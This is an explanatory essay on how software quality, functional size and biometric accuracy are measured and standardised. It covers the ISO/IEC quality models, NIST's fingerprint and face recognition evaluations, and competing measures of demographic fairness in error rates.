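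The critics ran into the same difficulty when they needed a result. In *SPQMM*, a doctoral thesis that Abran supervised, Al Qutaish (2007) analysed part of 9126 from the standpoint of metrology and then built a scheme for grading software products. To get one number for each characteristic, Al Qutaish had to assume that all its measures deserve equal weight. Al Qutaish acknowledges this limitation and suggests that organisations could derive weights statistically from how the measures vary together. Such weights would show which measures carry similar information, but not which ones matter to a hospital or a bank.

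### What the words are good for

Defenders of the ISO models can accept most of this criticism. A customer who checks the list while drafting a contract is less likely to forget security or recovery from crashes, and Buglione recommends using quality models as checklists early in a project. The list also lets people who use different measures see that they are addressing the same question.

Several groups have kept the standards' terms and added their own measures. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) describe ISO/IEC 9126 as an international consensus on terminology, and attach their own measures of source code to its terms for maintainability. The German research project Quamoco kept the top-level names from ISO/IEC 25010 and added its own measures and weights beneath them, as *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016) explains. In Quamoco's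 model, one property of the code can count against resource use, ease of analysis and correctness, so the project brought back the cross-links that ISO had removed in 1991.

Quamoco's developers had little choice but to add measures. *Operationalised product quality models and assessment* (2016), which describes their approach, reviews earlier attempts to apply the ISO model and concludes that everyone had to extend or adapt it. People also kept inventing new models despite the common vocabulary. Galli and colleagues searched publications since 2000 and found 23 families of models that try to cover software quality as a whole. A careless reader may think that "maintainability" scores from different families are on the same scale because they have the same name.

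### Functional size: five standards for one quantity

The size of a program is also hard to measure, though it seems easier than quality. Companies want to know it so they can estimate costs and compare productivity. Lines of code are a poor measure because people disagree about whether to count comments and how to count a statement that runs over several lines. Buglione cites an estimate that counts can vary by up to 500 percent as a result.

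Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed in the 1970s to measure what a program does for its users instead, in units called function points. Counters gave points for each kind of input, output and stored file. They then adjusted the total for 14 general features, such as performance and ease of installation, each of which they rated from 0 to 5:

adjusted size = raw points × (0.65 + 0.01 × sum of the 14 ratings)

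A program with 200 raw points could therefore score anywhere from 130 to 270, depending on the ratings. In 1998 ISO excluded this adjustment from functional size, reasoning that such features are not proportional to what the software does.

ISO/IEC 14143 gives the general rules. It defines functional size as a size derived from what users require the software to do, independently of the programming language or technology. It sets conditions that any counting method must satisfy but doesn't choose a method. Five methods became separate international standards: IFPUG (which descends from Albrecht's method), the British Mark II, the Dutch NESMA, the Finnish FiSMA and the newer COSMIC.

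COSMIC and IFPUG points are different units, and no single conversion factor is right for every function. COSMIC counts each movement of a group of data into, out of or within the software. A function that takes in a new address, stores it and shows a confirmation has three movements, so it gets 3 points. IFPUG would normally also give it 3, as a simple input, not counting the separate points IFPUG gives for stored files. But an elaborate input function with 20 data movements gets 20 points from COSMIC and only 6 from IFPUG, the most IFPUG allows for an input.

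ISO accepted all five methods and so avoided the kind of war of attrition that Farrell and Simcoe describe. Each method probably had users with years of project records in its units, and they would have lost the benefit of those records if another method had won. The drawback is that "500 function points" is incomplete without the name of the method. Engineers handle the same problem with Rockwell hardness by always writing the scale next to the number.

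### Counting weaknesses in code

ISO/IEC 5055 is much narrower than 25023. It lists weaknesses that a program can find in source code, and its measures are counts of how often each occurs. One example is code that passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker take control of the database. The standard groups the weaknesses under four of the characteristics in 25010: reliability, security, performance efficiency and maintainability.

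Here the measurand is defined fairly completely. A pattern in the code is either present or absent, whereas what counts as a "function" may be open to interpretation. If two analysis tools give different counts, engineers can look at the disputed lines and find out which tool is wrong.

In exchange, the measure covers less of software quality. Galli and colleagues note that fully automated methods in general can't measure how a product behaves from the outside, because they analyze only its source code. A tax program with no listed weaknesses may still calculate the wrong tax. Weaknesses also make failures and break-ins more likely, but the owner can't predict how many failures or break-ins to expect from the number of weaknesses.

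### Choi's case against relying on NIST

The legal scholar Bryan Choi thinks this difference between narrow and broad tasks explains half a century of American policy. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably conform to a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. Others have proposed similar uses of NIST's guidance. Choi (2025) argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that these uses rely on agreement that does not exist.

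Most of the evidence is historical. A 1965 law required NIST to develop uniform federal standards for computing. In 1972 NIST adopted the programming language COBOL as a standard and started checking whether compilers, which translate code for the machine, followed it. COBOL became the government's leading language. But NIST did not adopt standards for FORTRAN and BASIC until 1980, and for a time it told agencies to use only these three languages. Commercial developers moved to more capable languages, agencies ignored the rule, and NIST dropped it by the mid-1980s.

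Attempts to standardise the whole process of writing software did worse. In 1983 NIST recommended that developers draw up a detailed testing plan before writing any code. Projects planned entirely in advance tended to run late and over budget, while commercial firms ignored the advice and sold better software for less. NIST acknowledged in its guidance that no technique could guarantee error-free software.

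Encryption is the exception, because an encryption algorithm does one thing and experts can compare rival algorithms for strength and speed. NIST could therefore hold an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it published in 2001, and test whether products implement it correctly. By Choi's count, six of the nine federal computing standards that NIST still maintains concern cryptography.

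Even there, being able to measure quality was not enough. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator that outside experts suspected the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened. Leaked documents supported the suspicion in 2013, and NIST withdrew its approval.

Since 2013 NIST has mostly written voluntary frameworks for managing risk, which Choi says provide "at most" a common lexicon. A company may place itself in "Tier 1" of the cybersecurity framework, but no measurable standard makes it equivalent to other Tier 1 companies. The 2023 AI framework calls for organisations to measure their risks but leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement. A firm can adopt such a framework by documenting what it already does, so Choi objects to treating adoption as proof of reasonable care. Choi also doubts that a new agency would do better, because agencies are good at collecting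 expert consensus and software engineers have none on these questions.

NIST's failures had other causes too. Government auditors reported repeatedly that it lacked money and staff for the work, a standard took three to five years to complete, and the 1995 law favouring consensus standards reduced its role. Choi replies that NIST had the same reputation and legal powers in every field of computing, yet only its cryptographic standards lasted. This argument is persuasive for broad standards of good software but less so for narrow ones, since the COBOL compiler checks worked for years and ISO/IEC 5055 applies the same approach to weaknesses in code. Choi also acknowledges that encryption had advantages besides being easy to measure, including the National Security Agency's constant interest in it.

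### The same model for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the 2011 quality model to AI systems. It keeps the eight characteristics and adds sub-characteristics that ordinary software had not seemed to need. Reliability now includes robustness, usability includes transparency and the user's ability to control the system, and security includes "intervenability", meaning an operator can step in before the system does harm. The standard also allows for machine-learning systems often getting some cases wrong, so "correct" can't mean correct every time. Like 25010, it defines terms and leaves the formulas to other documents.

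The new draft of 25023 already contains a formula that people could use for such systems, and illustrates it with image recognition. If a program misclassifies 10 of 100 images, its "functional accuracy" is 0.9. ISO/IEC add that values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, "depending on context". The formula has no term for uncertainty. The tester chooses the images, and choosing easy ones will raise the score.

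## Biometric accuracy: agreement through repeated common tests

The makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems faced the problem of hand-picked test images long before ISO and IEC put an image-recognition score into a draft on software quality. Their field, biometrics, is the automatic recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. In the 1990s its engineers had no shared terms for errors. They now have shared definitions and an international testing standard, and suppliers advertise their places in rankings that NIST publishes.

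### One mistake with two names

In the 1990s, a "very large country" asked suppliers to bid for a nationwide biometric identification system. The suppliers wrote back asking what it meant, and the country contacted James Wayman, a biometrics researcher in California. Wayman told the story at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*.

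Suppliers and buyers came from two traditions that named errors differently. Engineers who built door locks thought of a person who claims to be enrolled in the system. Engineers who built large registers, such as those for welfare benefits, thought of a person who claims not to be enrolled yet. The same mistake by the software then gets opposite names:

| What the software does | At a locked door | At a benefits register |
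|---|---|---|
| Wrongly matches two different people | false acceptance | false rejection |
| Fails to match two samples from one person | false rejection | false acceptance |

A buyer who asked for a false rejection rate below 1 percent could therefore receive bids that referred to either mistake.

*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) dealt with this by also naming errors after the comparison instead of the person's claim. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly declares a non-match. Both rates have the same meaning whether the system is used at a door or at a register.

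"Acceptance" and "rejection" are still useful for describing the outcome of a whole visit. Suppose a door allows three tries, with an FNMR of 5 percent and an FMR of 0.01 percent. If the tries were independent, the door would reject a rightful user with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent, and admit an impostor with probability of about 0.03 percent. In practice, a user with worn fingertips who fails once will probably fail again, so the true rejection rate is higher. That rate also includes visits when the sensor gets no usable image.

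### From a score to two error rates

A matcher compares two samples and produces a similarity score. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match if the score is above it. The scores are not probabilities and have no common scale. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST's biometrics team, explains that one product's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100.

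Take an invented test with 1,000 comparisons of people with themselves and 100,000 comparisons between different people:

| Threshold | Missed matches | FNMR | False matches | FMR | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 20 | 2% | 100 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 80 | 8% | 10 | 0.01% | 99.9% |

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful users. To draw a detection error trade-off (DET) curve, the tester calculates both error rates at thresholds across the whole range of scores and plots one rate against the other. Engineers usually use logarithmic axes so that they can tell very accurate systems apart. Neither axis shows the threshold, so they can compare two products with different scoring scales by comparing their FNMRs at the same FMR.

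The last column shows why a buyer can learn so little from a single accuracy figure. The thresholds of 60 and 80 give almost the same percentage, though the system turns away four times as many rightful users at 80. A program that always answered "different people" would score 99.0 percent without recognising anyone. The percentage also depends on the mix of comparisons, which the tester chooses.

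Grother and colleagues list what a buyer should ask when a supplier claims to be "99.5% accurate". If the figure is a rate of correct acceptance, the buyer should ask at what rate of false acceptance the supplier measured it. If it is the share of searches that put the right person at the top of a list, the buyer should ask how many people were in the database. Some engineers quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, dismiss this figure as operationally meaningless. An airport and a gym have different reasons to fear each error, and neither has any particular reason to choose the threshold that makes the two rates equal.

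Database size matters because a search consists of many comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in a database of N people returns at least one false match would be

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is about 10 percent when 1,000 people are enrolled and 63 percent when 10,000 are. Engineers therefore report separate error rates for searches and state the number of people enrolled.

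### How NIST runs a test

NIST has worked on fingerprint recognition with the FBI since the 1960s. *NIST Biometrics Evaluations and Developments* (Garris and Wilson, 2005) describes the method NIST developed for comparing products.

The first requirement is data that the developers have never seen. By 2005 NIST held fingerprints of about 16 million people, supplied by police forces, border officials and other agencies. Most of the newer records were too sensitive to publish. The 2018 face recognition test used 26.6 million photographs, which NIST also kept from the participants.

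Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own machines. For NIST's 2019 report *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, developers supplied the software as compiled libraries with a prescribed interface, so that NIST could run it without learning how it worked, which protected trade secrets. The software is not allowed to learn from the test images during testing. In one series of fingerprint tests, it also had to finish each comparison within 10 milliseconds, so developers could not improve accuracy by using unlimited computing time.

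The identity labels on the records are sometimes wrong. Someone arrested in two states may have two identity numbers, and a clerk may have given two people the same one. NIST uses one or more matchers to find pairs labelled as the same person that score very low, and pairs labelled as different people that score very high. Trained fingerprint examiners then look at these pairs and correct the labels. Garris and Wilson call this step costly but most necessary.

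The step can't catch every error, because the examiners see only pairs that a matcher has flagged. NIST estimated that about 1 in 1,000 labels in government databases were wrong, so in one evaluation it cut off its graphs at an error rate of 0.001. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pairs labelled as the same person really show different people. Perfect software would reject those 10 and get an FNMR of 0.1 percent. Wayman and colleagues point out that weaker software may wrongly accept such pairs and avoid the penalty, so wrong labels hurt the reputation of the best products most.

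NIST also repeats its trials. In one study, it divided 60,000 people at random into ten groups of 6,000 and compared every probe print with every stored print in the same group, which produced 36 million scores per group. It then drew a trade-off curve for each group and marked how far the curves spread around their average. If two products differ by less than that spread, the difference gives a buyer little reason to prefer one.

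Changing the source of the fingerprints can affect measured accuracy more than changing the group of people. Wayman and colleagues cite a NIST test in which one product's false non-match rate ranged from 0.45 to 1.55 percent across four government databases, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The product did better than a competitor on one of these databases and worse on another. Testers therefore have to report the database as well as the product.

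Finally, NIST publishes the results with the developers' names, so suppliers can't hide poor results and can use good ones in sales. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in NIST's latest face identification benchmark.

### From FERET to continuous testing

Serious government testing of face recognition began with FERET, a programme that the US Department of Defense sponsored in the 1990s. It gave researchers a shared collection of photographs and tested their algorithms on a common set of images. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed in 2000 and covered commercial products as well as prototypes.

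The early tests were separate events, but NIST later let developers submit software at any time, free of charge and from any country. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, Charles Romine, then head of NIST's information technology laboratory, told Congress in 2020 that 16 organisations took part in 2013 and that the 2018 test covered 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university. By February 2024 the evaluation of one-to-one comparisons alone listed 560 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories*.

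The 2018 test found that accuracy had improved far more since 2013 than between 2010 and 2013, because developers had switched to deep neural networks. The best algorithms failed in about 0.25 percent of searches of police photographs. Grother and colleagues report that one American developer's FNMR fell from 28 percent in 2017 to under 0.2 percent in 2023, at a fixed FMR of one in a million. Because that FNMR is so close to NIST's old estimate of labelling errors, accurate labels matter more than they did when the software was poor.

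Under continuous testing, a developer who submits a new version every few months can learn which changes raise the score, even without ever seeing the images. Some of those changes may help only with NIST's photographs. Using several collections of images reduces this risk.

NIST has since renamed the programme. Tests of who is in a picture are now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and tests of age estimation, image quality and the like have a separate name. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between leading products in searches were narrowing, and that suppliers were competing on profile views and on how well their software copes with large databases. A month later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders changed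 from one benchmark to another. Since October 2026, new participants have had to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparisons before entering the search evaluation, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

### From a British guide to an international standard

Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, wrote the first version of the best-practice guide with Wayman in February 2000. Testers had been using contradictory methods for two decades, and even single organisations had changed theirs between tests. The guide drew heavily on two NIST documents, one of them a protocol for testing voice recognition.

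Mansfield and Wayman then used their own advice in a British test programme covering seven products based on six technologies, which they say taught them much about the first version's shortcomings. They also received extensive comments from others in the field. They took account of both in the second version, in August 2002, much as scientists had improved the thermometer.

ISO and IEC set up a subcommittee on biometrics, SC 37, in the same month. The American National Standards Institute had proposed it, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). An American committee was soon drafting a standard on biometric testing, and NIST contributed what it had learned from its fingerprint and face tests. By early 2005, SC 37's own drafts included the same work. ISO and IEC published the result in 2006 as ISO/IEC 19795-1. The contents list of the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1:2006* (2006), includes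 two rules on sample size that had appeared in the guide.

The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines the error rates and sets requirements for planning a test, collecting the data and reporting the results. It does not cover deliberate attempts to fool a system, for example with a mask, so a low FMR is not evidence that a product resists them. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), which sets the rules of an industry certification programme, makes the ISO/IEC standard a normative reference, so the programme's own requirements depend on it.

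ISO/IEC 2382-37 standardizes biometric terms. It was meant partly to clear up the word "match", which could mean either that two samples came from the same person or that the software classified them that way. Garris and Wilson used it in the first sense in 2005 and had to warn readers that they did not mean the second. The standard uses "mated" for two samples from the same person and "comparison" for checking two samples against each other. Biometric Update reports that the standard defines just over 200 terms and that Wayman expects a fourth edition in 2027 to add 30 or 40 more.

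Not everyone used the terms after they were published. At a NIST conference in 2010, Wayman and colleagues pointed out that NIST's own fingerprint tables wrote "false accept rate" where they meant false match rate, and that the group responsible did not report results in the ISO format. In 2020, Romine told Congress that NIST followed the guidance and metrics of the ISO standards in its evaluations. NIST had contributed much of the standards' content, so it had less to change than most.

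### Three kinds of test

In 1999 NIST distinguished three kinds of biometric test, and the British guide and the ISO standard both adopted the distinction.

| Kind | What the testers do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | run software on stored samples | large, cheap and repeatable | leaves out the behaviour of users |
| Scenario | watch volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up | includes the sensor and the people | a few hundred volunteers, and never quite repeatable |
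| Operational | measure a system in everyday use | real users and real conditions | testers often can't tell who is an impostor |

NIST's large evaluations are technology tests. Unlike tests in which people take part, they should give the same numbers when rerun with the same software and images.

In 1991 Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, tested a device that recognises people by the shape of their hands and measured an equal error rate of 0.2 percent. In 1993 it tested a nearly identical device at the same threshold and got 5 percent, and the manufacturer asked for an explanation. An internal enquiry found that one volunteer's private experiments with hand placement had raised both the false acceptance and false rejection rates 25-fold, and Sandia withdrew the report. When the National Physical Laboratory tested a very similar device in 2000, again at the same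 threshold, it measured 0.7 percent for false acceptance and 0.5 percent for false rejection.

In an operational test, the operator can estimate how often a gate wrongly turns travellers away but not how often it lets impostors through, because the rejected travellers complain and the successful impostors do not. Real impostors also try to look like someone else, while "impostors" in a scenario test normally present their own face or hand.

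Wayman and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of test measure "incommensurate quantities", so differences between their results should surprise nobody. In the terms of the steel rod example, the tests have different measurands. That is a good reason not to copy a technology test's FNMR into the plans for an airport. The test is still useful to the airport, because software that makes ten times as many errors as its rivals on stored photographs is unlikely to make fewer errors than they do at the gate. When NIST certified fingerprint systems after 2001, it certified their accuracy on the test datasets and expressly did not certify their fitness for any particular government use.

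### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a tester compares fingerprints from different people 30,000 times and sees no false match. The FMR may still be above zero. If its true value is p, the chance of seeing no error in N independent comparisons is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

This falls to 5 percent when Np is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the FMR is below 3/N, or 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 comparisons. Testers call this the rule of 3.

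A test with no errors gives only an upper limit on the error rate. A buyer who wants an estimate of the rate needs to see some errors, and NIST's voice recognition protocol gave a rule of 30 for this. With 30 observed errors, the tester can be 90 percent confident that the true rate lies within 30 percent of the measured one. This is because a count of about 30 typically varies by its square root, 5.5, or 18 percent, and a 90 percent range extends 1.64 times as far, or 30 percent. If the FMR is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 300,000 comparisons to see 30 errors, ten times as many as for the upper limit.

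Both rules assume independent comparisons, and strict independence is very expensive. No person may appear in more than one comparison between different people, so 30,000 comparisons need 60,000 volunteers and 300,000 need 600,000. Testers instead compare everyone with everyone else. With 250 volunteers this gives

250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125

pairs, apparently enough for the rule of 3. But each volunteer appears in 249 of them. If one person's prints resemble many others, a test that happens to include that person will show a cluster of false matches, and a test that happens to leave the person out may show none. The 31,125 results contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

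The same difficulty affects the FNMR when volunteers make several attempts each. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take the same effort: 200 people who make six attempts each, or 240 people who make one. The first gives 1,200 attempts, but a person who fails once is more likely to fail again. Statisticians often describe this with a correlation ρ between attempts by the same person. The number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is then

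1,200 / (1 + 5ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,200 attempts are equivalent to 343 independent ones, still more than 240. The two tests are equally informative when ρ is 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise testers to recruit as many people as they can, and only then to collect enough attempts from each to satisfy the rules. They add that once a test passes a certain size, the choice of volunteers and surroundings causes more error than the number of attempts.

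Wayman and colleagues go further in their 2010 paper, arguing that these calculations do not suit technology tests at all. The calculations assume that samples are drawn at random from some larger collection, but NIST's databases contain whatever agencies happened to gather, often after somebody has removed blank or poor images. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the difference between two algorithms is statistically significant "given the size of the test". Their objection is sound if "significant" means that the difference would hold for all travellers. The calculations are still useful for rejecting claims, since a supplier who reports no false matches in 1,000 comparisons can't have shown an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on any population.

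### Why agreement was possible

Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they don't. Examiners may disagree about a smudged print, and some records are mislabeled, but nobody disputes that a true answer exists or that a matcher should find it. There was no comparable answer against which to check a software quality score.

Testers contradicted one another for years even though a true answer existed. To agree, they also needed someone to collect the data, correct the labels and run everyone's software under the same conditions. Few suppliers could have afforded to do this, and a supplier's competitors would not have trusted its results. NIST had decades of experience with the FBI and no product to sell. It wrote its own fingerprint software but gave it away, and Garris and Wilson considered such expertise necessary for a credible tester.

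Suppliers took part in NIST's tests because a large customer, the US government, was following the results, so even a supplier who disliked a test could hardly ignore it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began building US-VISIT, a system that recorded foreign visitors' fingerprints at the border. NIST tested the matching software for it and found that two index fingers were enough to confirm a traveller's identity, but a reliable search of a large database required ten fingers. According to Romine, the Department of Homeland Security used NIST's research when it moved the system to ten prints.

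Congress had also made NIST legally responsible for helping to set biometric standards through the USA PATRIOT Act and the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act, which included developing and certifying a standard for checking the identity of visa applicants. The Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and other agencies supplied more records than any volunteer study could have collected.

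The dates suggest that the laws did more to speed up agreement than to start it. Before September 2001, NIST had distinguished the three kinds of test, the first British guide had appeared, and the first FRVT had taken place. The international subcommittee and its standard came afterwards. If Congress had ordered a standard in 1995, before anyone had much experience with common tests, the committee might well have spent years arguing over what "false rejection" meant.

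The arrangement depends heavily on one institution, NIST. National laboratories can check a kilogram against their own experiments, but another laboratory can't repeat NIST's face recognition test because it may not have the photographs. It also can't build an equally difficult collection, because nobody can reproduce the conditions in which officials took the photographs. Outsiders accept the rankings because they trust NIST and because the method is public.

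The agreement also covers only measurement. NIST can tell an airport how many rightful travellers a product will reject on a given set of photographs when the FMR is one in a million, but the airport has to decide whether one in a million is the right target. An average FMR can hide large differences between groups. NIST has measured those differences with the same methods since 2019, but experts have had much more trouble agreeing on a single number to describe them.

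## Biometric errors across demographic groups: which number sums them up

NIST compares demographic groups by calculating the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) for each one, and few engineers dispute how to do that. It is harder to summarize these rates in one number, because the choice of summary number can change which product looks fairest.

### What NIST found in 2019

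*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

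They applied one threshold per algorithm to everybody, because nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead compared groups' FNMRs at the same FMR, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false matches. This practice is now uncommon, but *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still includes figures with a separate threshold for each group, for comparison with older work, while urging researchers to stop using them.

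False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration photographs, false matches were generally most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Women had 2 to 5 times as many false matches as men. Children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

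For false non-matches, the differences between groups depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest FNMRs, but in the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher FNMRs than other people. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to give good images of people of all races, while border cameras have to work fast in poor conditions. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the camera alone can cause such a difference. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, overexposure washes out fair skin, and an unadjusted camera photographs very tall or very short people at an angle.

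Better photography reduces false non-matches, but false matches occur even with excellent images. They become more common in a group when the algorithm scores its members as more similar to one another. The reason could be that the training data has too few images of that group, but Romine told Congress that NIST had not studied cause and effect.

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, used the same study to argue that facial recognition works far better across groups than widely reported, and stressed that the most accurate products had "undetectable" differences. NIST did find undetectable differences in false positives for some algorithms that search databases, but it found large differences in most of the algorithms it tested.

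### Four ways to summarise a list

NIST's study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, far too many for lawmakers or for a buyer who wants to rank a hundred products. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, pointed out that governments in Europe, America and Australia were adopting or proposing rules against discrimination by biometric systems, but that no standard explained how to measure it.

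Suppose a system has FMRs of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.001 in three groups. The simplest summaries are the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.00099, and their ratio, 100. Another option is to divide the highest rate by the geometric mean, which for three groups is the cube root of the product of their rates:

0.001 / ∛(0.00001 × 0.00002 × 0.001) = 0.001 / 0.0000585 ≈ 17

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every group with every other. For K groups with error rates eᵢ, and with a correction for small numbers of groups, it is

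G = [K / (K − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K Σᵢ eᵢ)

It gives 0 if all the rates are equal and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. Here are the results for the system just described (A) and three other invented ones:

| System | False matches per 100,000 comparisons in each group | Worst minus best | Worst / best | Worst / geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 100 | 99 | 100 | 17 | 0.96 |
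| B | 1, 100, 100 | 99 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 17 | 0.96 |
| D | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B is worse than A for one group and better for none, yet it looks fairer by the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient because two groups are now badly affected instead of one. C makes a tenth of A's errors in every group, but only the simple difference reflects the improvement. D gets a perfect score on every measure, although no group does better with it than with A, B or C.

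This also happens with real software. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether AI models that accept both images and text could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The most accurate model had an equal error rate of about 5 percent, and another, at 34 percent, was close to guessing. At the thresholds that gave these error rates, the most accurate model had the smallest difference in FMR between ethnic groups of any model tested. But its Gini coefficient was higher than the weaker model's, at 0.092 against 0.059.

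Each measure therefore reflects a judgement about what is unfair. Someone who cares about how many extra people a system wrongly matches has reason to prefer the difference, while someone who thinks no group should bear a hundred times another's risk, however small, will prefer a ratio.

### Rare errors and convenient groups

The ratio of worst to best also has a statistical weakness, because it divides by the lowest rate, which is the hardest to measure. By the rule of 30, a tester needs about 3 million independent comparisons within a group to estimate an FMR of 0.00001 reasonably well. If the test finds no false matches in that group, the ratio is undefined. The geometric mean draws on every group, so one very low rate affects it less. A single zero still makes the geometric mean zero, but the Gini coefficient can still be calculated.

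The Gini coefficient is easier to manipulate through the choice of groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have a coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two produces two groups with 10 errors each, and the coefficient falls to 0. Splitting groups more finely makes it more likely that a tester will find some difference, because there are more groups to compare, as the biometrics researcher Schuckers warned in a talk covered in Biometric Update's *Sound method for measuring biometric bias important, tricky and in progress*.

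### Combining the two kinds of error

A buyer who wants a single figure must also decide how much false matches matter compared with false non-matches. de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, in which α is the weight on false matches:

1 − [α × (largest difference in FMR) + (1 − α) × (largest difference in FNMR)]

NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate in 2021, which uses ratios:

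(worst FMR / best FMR)^α × (worst FNMR / best FNMR)^(1 − α)

Howard and colleagues then proposed a weighted average of the two Gini coefficients, called GARBE. Suppose that system A also has FNMRs of 1, 2 and 3 percent in its three groups, and that both kinds of error get equal weight. The last column shows what would happen if the developer removed the hundredfold difference in false matches altogether:

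| Combined measure | Perfect score | System A | With equal FMRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 | 0.9895 | 0.9900 |
| Inequity Rate | 1 | 17 | 1.7 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate hardly changes when false match rates differ between groups, because these rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that their differences almost vanish in the sum. Howard and colleagues found the same in NIST's results for 126 algorithms, which they copied by hand from the 2019 charts. More than 95 percent of the scores lay between 0.9 and 1, and α, the weight given to false matches, typically had to reach 0.99 before false matches contributed half of the measured unfairness. A buyer who set α to 0.5 to treat both errors equally would in practice ignore false matches.

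The Inequity Rate avoids this problem but has no upper limit and fails when a group has no errors. Of the three measures, only GARBE met all the criteria that Howard and colleagues set for a useful measure. This is weaker evidence for GARBE than it seems, because they wrote both the criteria and the measure, but the fault they found in the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is real.

Howard and colleagues also recommend looking at accuracy and fairness together and discarding any algorithm that another beats on both. That reduced the 126 candidates to nine. Among the most accurate of these, one had an FNMR of 0.22 percent and a GARBE of 0.54. Another was less accurate but fairer, with an FNMR of 0.38 percent and a GARBE of 0.37. They leave the choice between the two to the people who design the system.

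No fixed α can suit every use, because a false match at a locked door lets in an intruder, while one in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that the number of false matches in a search also depends on who is in the database. Suppose system A produces false matches only within groups, and the police list holds 1,000 people from the group with the lowest FMR and 10 from the group with the highest. An innocent person from either group then has about a 1 percent chance of a false match per search. If the list holds 1,000 people from each group, the chance stays at about 1 percent for the group with the lowest FMR but rises to about 63 percent for the group with the highest.

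### NIST's later results

Much of NIST's report IR 8429 is about how to summarize differences in error rates across demographic groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* covered the 2022 draft. NIST found no measure perfectly suited to its results, but its leading candidate was the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this ratio for false non-match rates, while scores for false match rates ranged from slightly over 6 to more than 300.

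The developer Corsight AI announced at the time that its false match rates were equal for black and white people. Its FMR score in NIST's table was 20.63. Both can be true because NIST compared many more groups, but a customer who read only the announcement would not have known about the results for the others.

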